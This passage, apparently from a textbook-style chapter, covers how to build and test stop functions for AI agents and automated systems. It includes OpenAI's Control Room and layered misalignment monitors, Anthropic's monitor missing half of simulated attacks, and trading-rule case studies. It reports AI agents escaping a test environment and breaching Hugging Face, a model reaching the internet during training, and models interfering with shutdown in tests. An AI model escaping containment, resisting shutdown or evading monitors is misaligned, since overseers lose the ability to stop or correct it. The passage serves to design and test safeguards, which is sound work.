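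*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier version or its data to an earlier state. The shop saves a copy of its refund records each hour. After stopping the agent, staff restore the last copy made before the fault and re-enter the legitimate changes made since. They can also restore the previous version of the agent's program. But restoring a database does not bring back money that has left the bank or unsend an email, so rollback must include steps to repair effects outside the system, such as asking customers to return the money.

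### Keeping the stop outside the system

A stop should not rely on the part that may have failed. If the refund agent's own program contains the stop function, a fault that freezes the program can also disable the stop. The agent should also have no permission to change the stop, its limits or the account that operates it. This includes an agent that has never resisted a shutdown, because ordinary software errors can also change settings.

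OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs that use its models in research, shows one way to achieve this separation. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code obtains a unique identification number from Control Room. A job that runs a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is acceptably safe.
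2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the number. Control Room records the job as terminated and denies its later requests for output.

OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because researchers write many different programs and change them often. A stop inside each program would work only if every researcher built and maintained it correctly, and the engine has fewer routes to check. The company also looks continuously for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report. This search matters because a central stop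 can stop only the jobs connected to it.

Control Room stops the model's output, but a program that an agent has already launched may keep running without it. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident describes separate tools, then in development, for halting whole evaluation jobs by type, agent or task. Stopping a research agent completely requires both kinds of control.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Two devices with separate software may still share a power supply, a network or an administrator's password. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may overlook the same mistakes the agent does. An engineer should list what the stop needs to work and what could go wrong with the system, then look for anything that appears on both lists.

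### When the signal disappears

A stop command can't get through a broken connection, so engineers design the system to run only while it receives a continuous signal. In a typical emergency-stop circuit, current flows during normal operation, and pressing the button interrupts it, which stops the machine. An accidentally cut wire has the same effect. If pressing the button sent a current instead, a cut wire would go unnoticed until someone needed the button.

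Control Room applies the same principle to software. If the service fails, the inference engine denies all requests until the service returns. In November 2026 The Insider reported that this arrangement already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models and would extend to the company's other research within days. Denying requests by default makes Control Room's reliability more important, because one outage can interrupt every connected job. Administrators may feel pressure to add an exception that lets jobs continue during an outage, which would restore the original weakness.

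A system that loses its signal should go to its safe state, which may not be "off". A hospital ventilator that loses its connection to an AI controller should continue on preset basic settings and sound an alarm, because switching off could kill the patient. The designer also has to set how long a signal must be missing before the system reacts. A warehouse robot that halts after a gap of a hundredth of a second may stop repeatedly throughout the day because of harmless radio interference, while one that waits ten seconds could hit someone.

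### What can set off a stop

The simplest trigger is a *human report*. For example, a customer may tell the shop that she received a refund for a coat she kept. People can recognise faults that nobody anticipated and explain what they saw. But someone must notice the problem, know whom to tell and persuade that person to act. Reports are therefore poor triggers for faults that cause harm within seconds or look normal from outside.

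A *fixed limit* triggers the stop when a measurement crosses a set value, such as $2,000 in refunds a day or one metre between a robot and a person. It is fast, and staff can understand and test it. However, it detects only what it measures, so an agent that refunds $1,900 a day to the wrong customers never triggers it.

A *statistical monitor* looks for patterns that have tended to precede trouble. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes one designed to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor estimates how the action would change the situation, using fixed rules for 85% of steps and a language model for the rest. It then looks up the probability that an agent in that situation, on that category of task, will break a rule within a certain number of steps. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent, pause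 for approval or suggest a safer alternative.

Suppose an agent has read nothing private so far. At each step it has a 10% chance of opening a private file and, once it has opened one, a 5% chance at each later step of sending the contents outside the company. At the start, the chance of a leak within ten steps is about 15%. Once the agent has opened a private file, the chance of a leak within the next ten steps rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). With a threshold of 30%, the monitor would intervene as soon as the agent opened a private file, before anything had left the company.

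*SafetyDrift* reports that a complete check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. This figure can apply only to steps that the fixed rules handle, because a language model takes far longer to answer. The prediction assumes that the agent's present situation is a good enough guide to what it will do next. If the shop gives its agent a new tool, probabilities based on the agent's past behaviour may no longer be accurate.

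An *AI monitor* reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and judges whether something is wrong. It can flag a refund that makes no sense even if the amount is ordinary, but its judgement can also fail. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. Axios reports that the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never.

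Based on these figures, a single pass would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. Checking again would help with the 12 that the monitor sometimes caught, but probably not with the 20 it always missed. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not measure how often the monitor would catch ordinary mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been patched.

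### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, 10,000 runs produce these results:

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.99 | 99.99 | 100.98 |
| No alarm | 0.01 | 9,899.01 | 9,899.02 |
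| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

There are about 101 alarms, of which one is real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is just under 1% (0.99 ÷ 100.98). The person who receives an alarm needs this figure rather than the 99% catch rate, which is the chance that a dangerous run sets off an alarm.

If every alarm caused an automatic halt, the company would interrupt about 100 harmless runs for each dangerous one. This may still be worthwhile. If a needless halt costs $20 in lost time, 100 of them cost $2,000, so the halts save money if they prevent more than about $2,000 of harm per dangerous run. But where stopping can hurt people, as when a driverless car makes an emergency stop on a motorway, 100 needless halts could do more damage than the fault they are meant to guard against.

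A second check can make the alarms much more reliable. If another monitor with the same accuracy reviews the 101 flagged runs, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about two alarms remain and one of them is real. However, the two monitors together miss about 2% of dangerous runs instead of 1%. In practice, both may flag the same unusual but harmless behaviour, which would leave more false alarms.

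It also helps to monitor the runs where danger is more common. If one in 100 runs by agents with payment access were dangerous, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The shop might therefore halt a payment agent after one alarm, but ask for a second opinion before halting an agent that only drafts product descriptions.

A milder first response lets a company act early, before it knows whether an alarm is correct. In a monitoring system that OpenAI described in July 2026, the monitor can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false, so a false alarm only delays the work. For the refund agent, the shop could hold payments after an alarm but let the agent keep answering customers' questions.

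### OpenAI's shutdown procedures since the summer of 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI relied more on staff to decide that an alert was serious. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in a test. Staff traced it to agents using a shared service in an unintended way, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. Earlier detection would not have helped much if the people who received the alert had made the same decision.

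OpenAI then made pausing the default when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which the monitoring system pages safety, security and research teams about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

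The new rule still depends on staff answering a page. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations if the staff it paged did not respond within a short period. In early September it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI said in the letter it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown, and that the company declined to hand over its records of the July breach. Axios describes the goal as autonomous procedures "for severe issues", so which incidents they would cover depends on how OpenAI defines "severe".

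By late October, OpenAI had described four automated layers in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the first three. Small classifiers called activation probes check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, allowing some false alarms to miss less. A reviewing model then examines recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. The case then goes to a further automated investigation and finally to human responders.

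The layers deal with the base-rate problem by applying checks that need little computing to many runs and more demanding checks to few. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, to look for what they missed. Internal use of Codex and training runs for the company's most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

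Control Room, announced in November, gave these monitors a direct way to act. The Insider reports that the monitor watching a training run can itself order Control Room to stop the run. The model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after the decision. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to avoid looking each one up again. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

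When people decide whether to stop the system, the 35-second halt uses little of the stop time budget. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging concerning activity, and it gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The halt would be about 1% of the total time, so faster alerts and decisions would save much more time than a faster halt. Having the monitor trigger the stop automatically would save the second 30 minutes, but nobody would have the chance to recognise a false alarm first.

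OpenAI reported that in September its system flagged, within 15 minutes, a model that had reached the live internet during training, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through the new monitors, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

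The September case is stronger evidence, because the monitors were running while the event unfolded. OpenAI built the expanded system after the July incident and knew what had happened, so the replay is a fairly easy test. It also measures when an alarm would have sounded, not whether staff would have stopped the agents. All these results come from OpenAI itself.

These procedures mainly protect OpenAI's research. Raj reports that the company's services for customers run on more centralised infrastructure, which already has systems for taking models down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, lists monitoring as one safeguard alongside training models to behave well, isolating them and blocking dangerous actions. Isolation is especially valuable when a stop is slow, because an agent without internet access can do less damage in an hour than one that can reach other companies'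 servers.

### Choosing between an automatic and a human trigger

The time available to prevent harm sometimes determines whether a person or an automatic trigger should stop the system. A person cannot react in time to a robot that will hit someone in half a second, so the trigger has to be automatic. In the pump example, the operator has 85 seconds to act, which may be enough if someone is at the desk. A wrongly rejected job applicant may have days before the employer fills the post, so a person can usually investigate before halting the software.

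Automatic and human triggers also make different mistakes. A fixed limit works the same way at any hour, but it cannot distinguish a fraudulent refund from a day of unusually heavy returns. A person can call the warehouse to check, but can also explain away a real warning, as OpenAI's responders did in June. Frequent false alarms make this more likely, so a company that relies on human judgement still has reason to improve its monitor.

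It is easier to hold someone accountable for a halt when a named person ordered it and can give reasons. An automatic halt also results from human decisions, but people may have chosen the monitor and set its threshold months earlier. The company should record who made those decisions, what evidence they used and when the threshold changed. Otherwise a manager tired of interruptions could raise the threshold, and nobody would be clearly responsible for the missed alarm. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an automatic trigger could supplement but not replace a person's ability to interrupt a high-risk system.

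The harm from the halt itself matters as much as the speed of the fault:

| | Stopping is cheap and easy to reverse | Stopping is costly or dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harm develops within seconds | The system halts automatically | The system moves automatically to a safe state planned for that fault |
| Harm takes minutes or longer | The system pauses automatically and a person decides whether it continues | A person decides by a deadline, and a prepared fallback takes over if nobody answers |

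The refund agent belongs in the bottom left cell. Its payments should pause at the daily limit or after an alarm, and a staff member should decide whether to release them. If nobody has decided by half past five, the payment service should hold the six o'clock queue until the next morning. Some customers will wait an extra night for a refund they are owed, which the shop can put right with an apology.

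## Testing the stop function

A useful test programme for a stop function starts with the separate parts, moves on to the whole chain, and then repeats the stop under worsening conditions. Each stage can expose faults that the previous one could not. Pressing a stop button once on an idle system shows little more than that the button is connected. The order also saves time, because an engineer who knows that every part works alone can look for the cause of a later failure in the connections between them.

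### Each component alone

An engineer first tests every part of the chain against its own limit. For the town's pumps, she applies a known pressure to the sensor, feeds a recorded fault to the detection software, sounds the alarm, presses each stop button and times the pumps as they slow down. At the online shop, staff revoke a test key and time how long the payment service keeps accepting it. A part fails if it does not respond, responds too slowly or gives the wrong result.

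These tests find worn brakes, flat batteries, expired passwords and inaccurate sensors. Testers should use the accounts of the people who may have to stop the system, because an administrator's account may work where a night-shift operator's account lacks permission.

### The whole chain from trigger to safe state

Next, the engineer sends the controller a false high-pressure reading, so that the entire chain runs without endangering the water main. She measures the time from the simulated fault to standstill and checks every condition of the safe state. The test fails if the pumps take longer to stop than the 155 seconds allowed by their specification, or if they stop in time but remain powered.

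Suppose the component tests show that detection takes 38 seconds, the alarm 4, the automatic device's waiting period 60, the command 5 and the pumps' slowdown 45, for a total of 152 seconds. In the full test, however, the pumps take 170 seconds to stop. The extra 18 seconds come from the sensor network, which sends its readings in batches every 20 seconds. The detection test missed this delay because the engineer fed the readings straight into the detection software.

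The tester should confirm the halt with an instrument that does not depend on the system. For the pumps, this could be a separate electricity meter. For the refund agent, it would be the payment service's records, since the agent's control screen might show "stopped" when only one of its two copies has halted. An engineer can stand in for the operator in this test and act after a fixed delay, because measuring how quickly real operators decide requires separate trials.

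### Under load, without a connection and in mid-task

A stop function that works under light load may fail when the system is busy, and a fault can itself create that load. For example, if a runaway refund agent has queued 5,000 requests and the payment service handles 1,000 a minute, a cancellation at the back of the queue will wait five minutes, by which time all the refunds will have gone through.

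Testers therefore repeat the whole-chain test under heavy load. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) specifies the load for algorithmic trading, in which computer programs set the terms of orders to buy and sell securities. Every year, firms must test their systems and controls, including the function that cancels orders in an emergency, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. That is a sensible minimum, but a runaway program can exceed it many times over.

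Testers also cut each connection in turn, including the ones that carry the stop command and the alarm, and time how long the system takes to reach its safe state. The system fails the test if it runs past the time allowed or resumes by itself when the connection returns. It also fails if the operator's screen shows "stopped" when the command never arrived, because the operator would have no reason to try another way to stop it.

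Finally, they stop the system while it is working. Suppose the shop requires that no payment leave more than two seconds after someone presses stop. Staff should press it while the agent is waiting for the model's answer, while it is sending a payment, and just after a payment has left but before the agent has recorded it. The test fails if even one payment leaves late. It also fails if a payment appears in the payment service's records but not in the agent's, because the agent might send it again later.

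### Fault injection

In the tests so far, the stop's own parts all work. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something under controlled conditions to see whether the protection still responds. They might:

- freeze the agent's program while it has a payment connection open
- switch off the service that carries stop commands
- let the stop function's own password expire
- fix the pressure reading at a normal value while the simulated pressure rises

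During fault injection, testers record whether the system reaches its safe state, how long this takes and whether anyone receives a warning. If the stop breaks but staff learn of it at once and can shut the system down another way, the protection as a whole has worked. The test fails if the stop breaks and nobody knows. Fault injection can also reveal hidden dependencies that the stop shares with the agent, such as a login server they both need.

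Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so engineers must test the stop function without relying on the model's cooperation. For example, a shop whose model requests refunds can replace the model with a simple program that keeps requesting them and ignores every instruction to stop. The stop function passes only if it ends the refund payments despite these requests.

Engineers should run the riskier tests on a separate copy of the system. The EU trading rules require this for several tests of algorithms, and require that stress tests not affect live trading. Even so, a mistake in returning to normal operation can be expensive. In October 2011, the US brokerage Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using the data when markets opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, according to the US Securities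 and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A copy of the system may not match the live one. For example, one live server may have older software or a different network setting. After testing the copy, engineers should therefore carry out a few harmless stops on every live machine, when a halt would cause little disruption.

### Restart

Restart tests begin with attempts that should fail. The engineer restores the mains power, reconnects the network, reboots the control server and tries to start the pumps with one signature instead of two. The pumps must not start during any of these attempts.

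She then carries out an authorised restart. The controller must load the correct software version, keep to any temporary limits and discard the commands that accumulated during the halt. The refund agent must finish its interrupted cases without paying anyone twice. The previous tests could not find faults in the restart, because they ended once the system had stopped.

The last step is to stop the system again. The first halt may have blown a fuse, or a tester may have revoked a key and forgotten to issue a new one. Either would leave the restarted system without a working stop.

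### How many successful tests are enough

A stop function that fails about one time in four would still pass ten tests in a row about 5% of the time. Testers therefore need many more than ten trials to support a claim that failures are rare.

Suppose a stop fails on exactly 1 demand in 100, a demand being an occasion on which someone or something needs the stop. It works on any one test with probability 0.99, and on *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs a run long enough that such a stop would pass every test at most 5% of the time:

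0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so the tester needs 299 tests without a failure. A stop that fails more than 1 time in 100 would be even less likely to pass them all.

If the plan allows one failure, the calculation must also include the probability that exactly one test fails. The condition becomes 0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, which requires 473 tests. Showing that a stop fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed is about three divided by the maximum failure rate being tested.

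The tester has to choose the plan before starting. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gives a bad stop two chances to pass. A stop that fails 1 time in 100 would pass this combined procedure about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92% instead of 95%. If engineers repair the fault, the tester should start counting again because the stop has changed.

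Running this many tests is much harder for machinery than for software. A computer can stop a simulated refund agent 2,995 times overnight. If each pump test takes half an hour, 299 tests take about 150 hours and 2,995 take almost 1,500 hours, or two months of continuous testing. The utility might test the control software thousands of times on simulated pumps and a few dozen times on real ones. It could then claim the low failure rate only for the software, and would need other evidence for the pumps, such as the manufacturer's records of how often their parts fail.

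### Why variety matters more than repetition

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations in which people will need to stop the agent. Pressing the same button 299 times while it is idle meets neither condition.

Repeating a test is useful for parts that fail at random. A worn electrical switch may stick once in 100 presses, so pressing it many times can reveal the problem. Software faults usually depend on the situation. If the stop command always fails while the agent is waiting for a bank to reply but works otherwise, the 299 tests of the idle agent reveal little more than one test would.

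Suppose the stop function fails only while the agent is waiting for a bank to respond, and that this is the case on 2% of the occasions when staff need to stop it. Repeating the test on an idle agent will never reveal the fault. If the tester draws 299 situations at random from realistic cases, the chance of missing it is 0.98²⁹⁹, or about 0.2%.

Randomly chosen tests support a claim about the overall failure rate if common situations appear in them more often than rare ones. To find as many faults as possible, a tester should also choose unusual situations. Six stages of the agent's work, four network conditions, three levels of load and four kinds of trigger make 288 combinations, so a programme of about 300 tests could try each one once. But passing all of them would not establish a failure rate of 1 in 100 or lower, because the tests would give rare and common situations equal weight.

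Realistic test cases are hard to choose because records of ordinary work mostly show the system working properly, whereas people need the stop when something has gone wrong. The tester should add situations from past incidents, near misses and faults that engineers consider possible. The tests will still miss situations nobody has imagined, so a figure such as 1 in 100 applies only to the stated range of conditions.

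### Proof tests for hidden failures

A stop function can pass every test before launch and still fail six months later because a battery runs down, a certificate expires or a valve seizes. If nobody uses the stop, the failure goes unnoticed. Proof tests are periodic tests that reveal such hidden failures.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. A failure that occurs at a random moment between two tests will, on average, come halfway through the interval and remain hidden for the other half. The average share of time for which the stop does not work is therefore roughly:

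unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With yearly tests, this gives 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1%, and with quarterly tests, 0.02 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If the specification allows 1 failure in 100 demands, hidden failures alone would use up the allowance under yearly testing.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that staff repair it at once, but a quick test may miss some failures. If a quarterly button test detects 80% of hidden failures, and only a full shutdown every five years reveals the rest, the average unavailability is 0.2% from the failures the button test can find plus 1% from those it cannot. The total of 1.2% is worse than a full test once a year would give.

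Proof tests work well for finding parts that have worn out, run down or expired. They rarely find a design error that has been in the software since launch, because a test that misses the error once will miss it every quarter. Changing the test situation each time gives the utility some chance of finding such errors.

### Which changes call for an immediate retest

A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. An AI system may change many times before its next scheduled test, and some changes can make a stop function inadequate even if the function itself stays the same. For example, if the shop later lets its refund agent send emails, a stop function that only blocks payments will no longer stop everything the agent does.

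In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, advises firms to consider retesting when they change an algorithm's decision rules, the way it places orders, the markets it trades in or its risk controls, including the logic of its kill switch. The same applies when they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a supplier or change access arrangements. The advice is not binding and covers only trading, but each of these changes has a counterpart in other AI systems.

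| Change | What can go wrong | What to test before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent takes more steps at once, or behaves in ways that the monitor does not recognise | The whole chain, with stops in mid-task |
| New tool | The stop does not reach the tool | A stop while the agent is using the tool |
| New permissions | The agent can now change the stop, its limits or another account | Attempts by a test program with the same permissions to change them, then the whole chain |
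| New supplier, server or network route | The command arrives late or goes to the old address | Stops under load and with each connection cut |
| Change to the stop or its trigger | Any part of the chain may fail | All five kinds of test |

The first three changes are common with AI agents and require an immediate retest. An outside developer may update a model without involving the shop, so the shop needs a contract that gives it notice or lets it stay on the tested version. If a security update cannot wait, the shop can install it and withhold the agent's payment access until the tests are complete.

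ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments may together amount to a material change that nobody has tested. To address this, a company could decide in advance to run a full retest after a set number of minor changes, such as ten.

A stop outside the AI system needs less retesting. If the payment service enforces the halt, a new model version does not alter the service's software, so most of the earlier evidence about the halt remains valid. Each new version puts that evidence in doubt if the halt depends on the agent's own program or on the model's behaviour.

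### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Algorithmic trading shows what happens when a company does not test in this way, and what the law can require. In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August, a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets, began sending orders that nobody wanted. The SEC's order traces the fault back several years:

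1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the SMARS servers.
2. In 2005, staff moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

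SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of several billion dollars and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to around $51 million.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not block orders, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The technology team searched for the cause while SMARS was still trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and this set off Power Peg there too.

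Several of the tests described above could have revealed these weaknesses. Sending a trial order through each of the eight servers would probably have exposed the missing update, while sending 299 through one correctly updated server would not. A load test would have shown the monitoring tool falling behind. If engineers had made a copy of SMARS send duplicate orders, they would have discovered that nobody knew when or how to disconnect it. Removing the new code in a trial could have shown that this made matters worse.

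From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. A whole-chain test that began with such an error, rather than a button press, would have revealed that the emails did not lead staff to act.

This account was written with hindsight, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC claims only that a second check of the installation "could have" prevented the losses. The lack of a procedure for halting SMARS is easier to judge, because it would have been a serious weakness whatever caused the fault.

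### What the US rule requires, and what Knight's reviews missed

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others direct access. The rule requires controls that systematically prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. A broker must review how well its controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists effective practices in its *Market Access Rule*, including periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification.

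Knight carried out reviews, but the first one mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. In that review, Knight did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the monitoring tool could not block an order. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required a different statement.

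Testing existing controls cannot reveal that a necessary control is missing. Reviewers have to start from the ways the system could cause harm and ask what would stop each one. After losing $7.5 million in 2011, Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and changed the system involved, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its order routers, financial limits, software installation and incident response.

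### What EU trading rules require each year

The EU's regulation is more specific about stopping. It has applied since January 2018, and its main requirements for a stop are these:

| Article | What a trading firm must do | How fast or how often |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each came from | "Immediately" |
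| 15(3) | Have its system disabled automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | At a number the firm sets in advance |
| 16(5) | Have its monitoring raise alerts about unexpected trading | Within five seconds |
| 16(4) | Test whether staff with the authority to act can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours | Periodically |
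| 14 | Test its continuity plans, which include shutting down without disrupting the market | Yearly |
| 10 | Test its systems and controls at twice their recent peak load | Yearly |
| 9 | Assess its systems and compliance, report the results and correct any deficiencies | Yearly |

The "kill functionality" in Article 12 of the regulation cancels orders that are still waiting, but does not reverse completed trades or necessarily prevent the program from sending new orders. At Knight, millions of orders had already become trades, so the automatic cut-off in Article 15(3) would have been more useful. It could have disabled the program before staff understood the fault.

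The firm's risk management function writes the yearly assessment report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. Several people therefore have a chance to notice a weak stop function, but they all work for the firm.

The provisions on the kill function and the yearly assessment are still in force. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a copy of the EU text in the legal database Better Regulation, lists no known changes since 2018. The UK kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU. British firms should check Article 9 in particular, because the PRA's *The Technical Standards (Revocation of MiFID Org Regulation) (Consequential Amendments) Instrument 2025* (2025) amended it from 23 October 2025.

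Even these rules, which set the load for a stress test, leave the firm to decide the number of trials, the acceptable failure rate and how many seconds count as "immediately". A legal duty also doesn't guarantee good practice. In 2024, following a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, EU regulators examined how firms control their orders before sending them. ESMA reports that most firms had such controls, but that they often implemented and managed them differently, and not always robustly.

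A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier still has a duty to control it. ESMA says that contracts should let a firm suspend outsourced trading without the supplier's consent or help. A firm can check this by running a stop test without any help from the supplier's staff. The online shop could do the same with its refund agent.

### Manual override as a control instead of a test

Companies preparing for the EU AI Act could repeat the mistake in Knight's reviews. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., December 2025) translates the Act's requirements into 66 checks. It divides these into controls, which concern procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves under specified conditions.

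For the manual override control, the assessor has to "confirm that a human operator can take control" of the system at any time while it is running. A careful assessor would test this by taking control of the running system. But the check sets no time limit, number of trials or condition for failure, so another assessor could accept a screenshot of the override button as evidence.

The tests include fault injection to check resilience, but a system can recover well from a broken server and still fail to stop on command. The mapping also leaves out sector-specific and application-specific standards, including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, which cover functional safety, the engineering of systems that have to work when something goes wrong. Buscemi and colleagues exclude them because the mapping is meant to apply to all sectors.

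The example is a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. According to the entry on manual override, engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and reclassify labels "during development". This does not establish whether anyone could override the system in a moving lorry. The example also lists a stress test and simulated attacks, but no fault injection.

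The mapping is still a useful starting point, because it links each legal requirement to something an assessor can look for. Buscemi and colleagues describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and encourage others to add procedures for their own fields. But a provider that only confirmed that an override exists would have no test result to compare with the thresholds that Article 9 of the AI Act requires. For the refund agent, a testable version of the check could require 299 stops in randomly drawn realistic cases, with no payment leaving more than two seconds after a staff member presses the button.

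## Testing whether people can intervene in time

When the engineer tested the whole chain at the town's pumps, she stood in for the operator and acted after a fixed delay. A real operator may miss the alarm, explain it away, respond too slowly or wait for a supervisor. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control whose timing and possible failures need testing, like those of any other control.

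### Four ways an overseer can fail

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what people need to oversee an AI system. The relevant information must reach them, and they must detect it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. An overseer who lacks any of these can fail in one of four ways, shown here for a bank employee who checks a loan-scoring model.

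| Failure | Example | What to measure | What not to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | She never opens the payslip that contradicts the score | Share of planted errors she can point out | Hours of training |
| Notices but trusts the system | She reads the payslip and assumes the model knows better | Share of errors she accepts after seeing the contrary evidence, compared with her decisions on similar cases without a score | Her statement that she knows about over-reliance |
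| Decides too late | She overrides the score after the rejection letter has gone | The full spread of decision times, and the share beyond the limit | The average time |
| Lacks authority or willingness | She thinks the score is wrong but does not want to explain a delay to her manager | Share of cases in which she judged an intervention necessary and did not make it | Her job description |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A louder alarm does not help people who, like the riders at Davis station, see the danger but do not press the button.

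### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image looked, and believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

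| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The percentages do not apply directly to hospitals, because the study used no real AI product and the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong.

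*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

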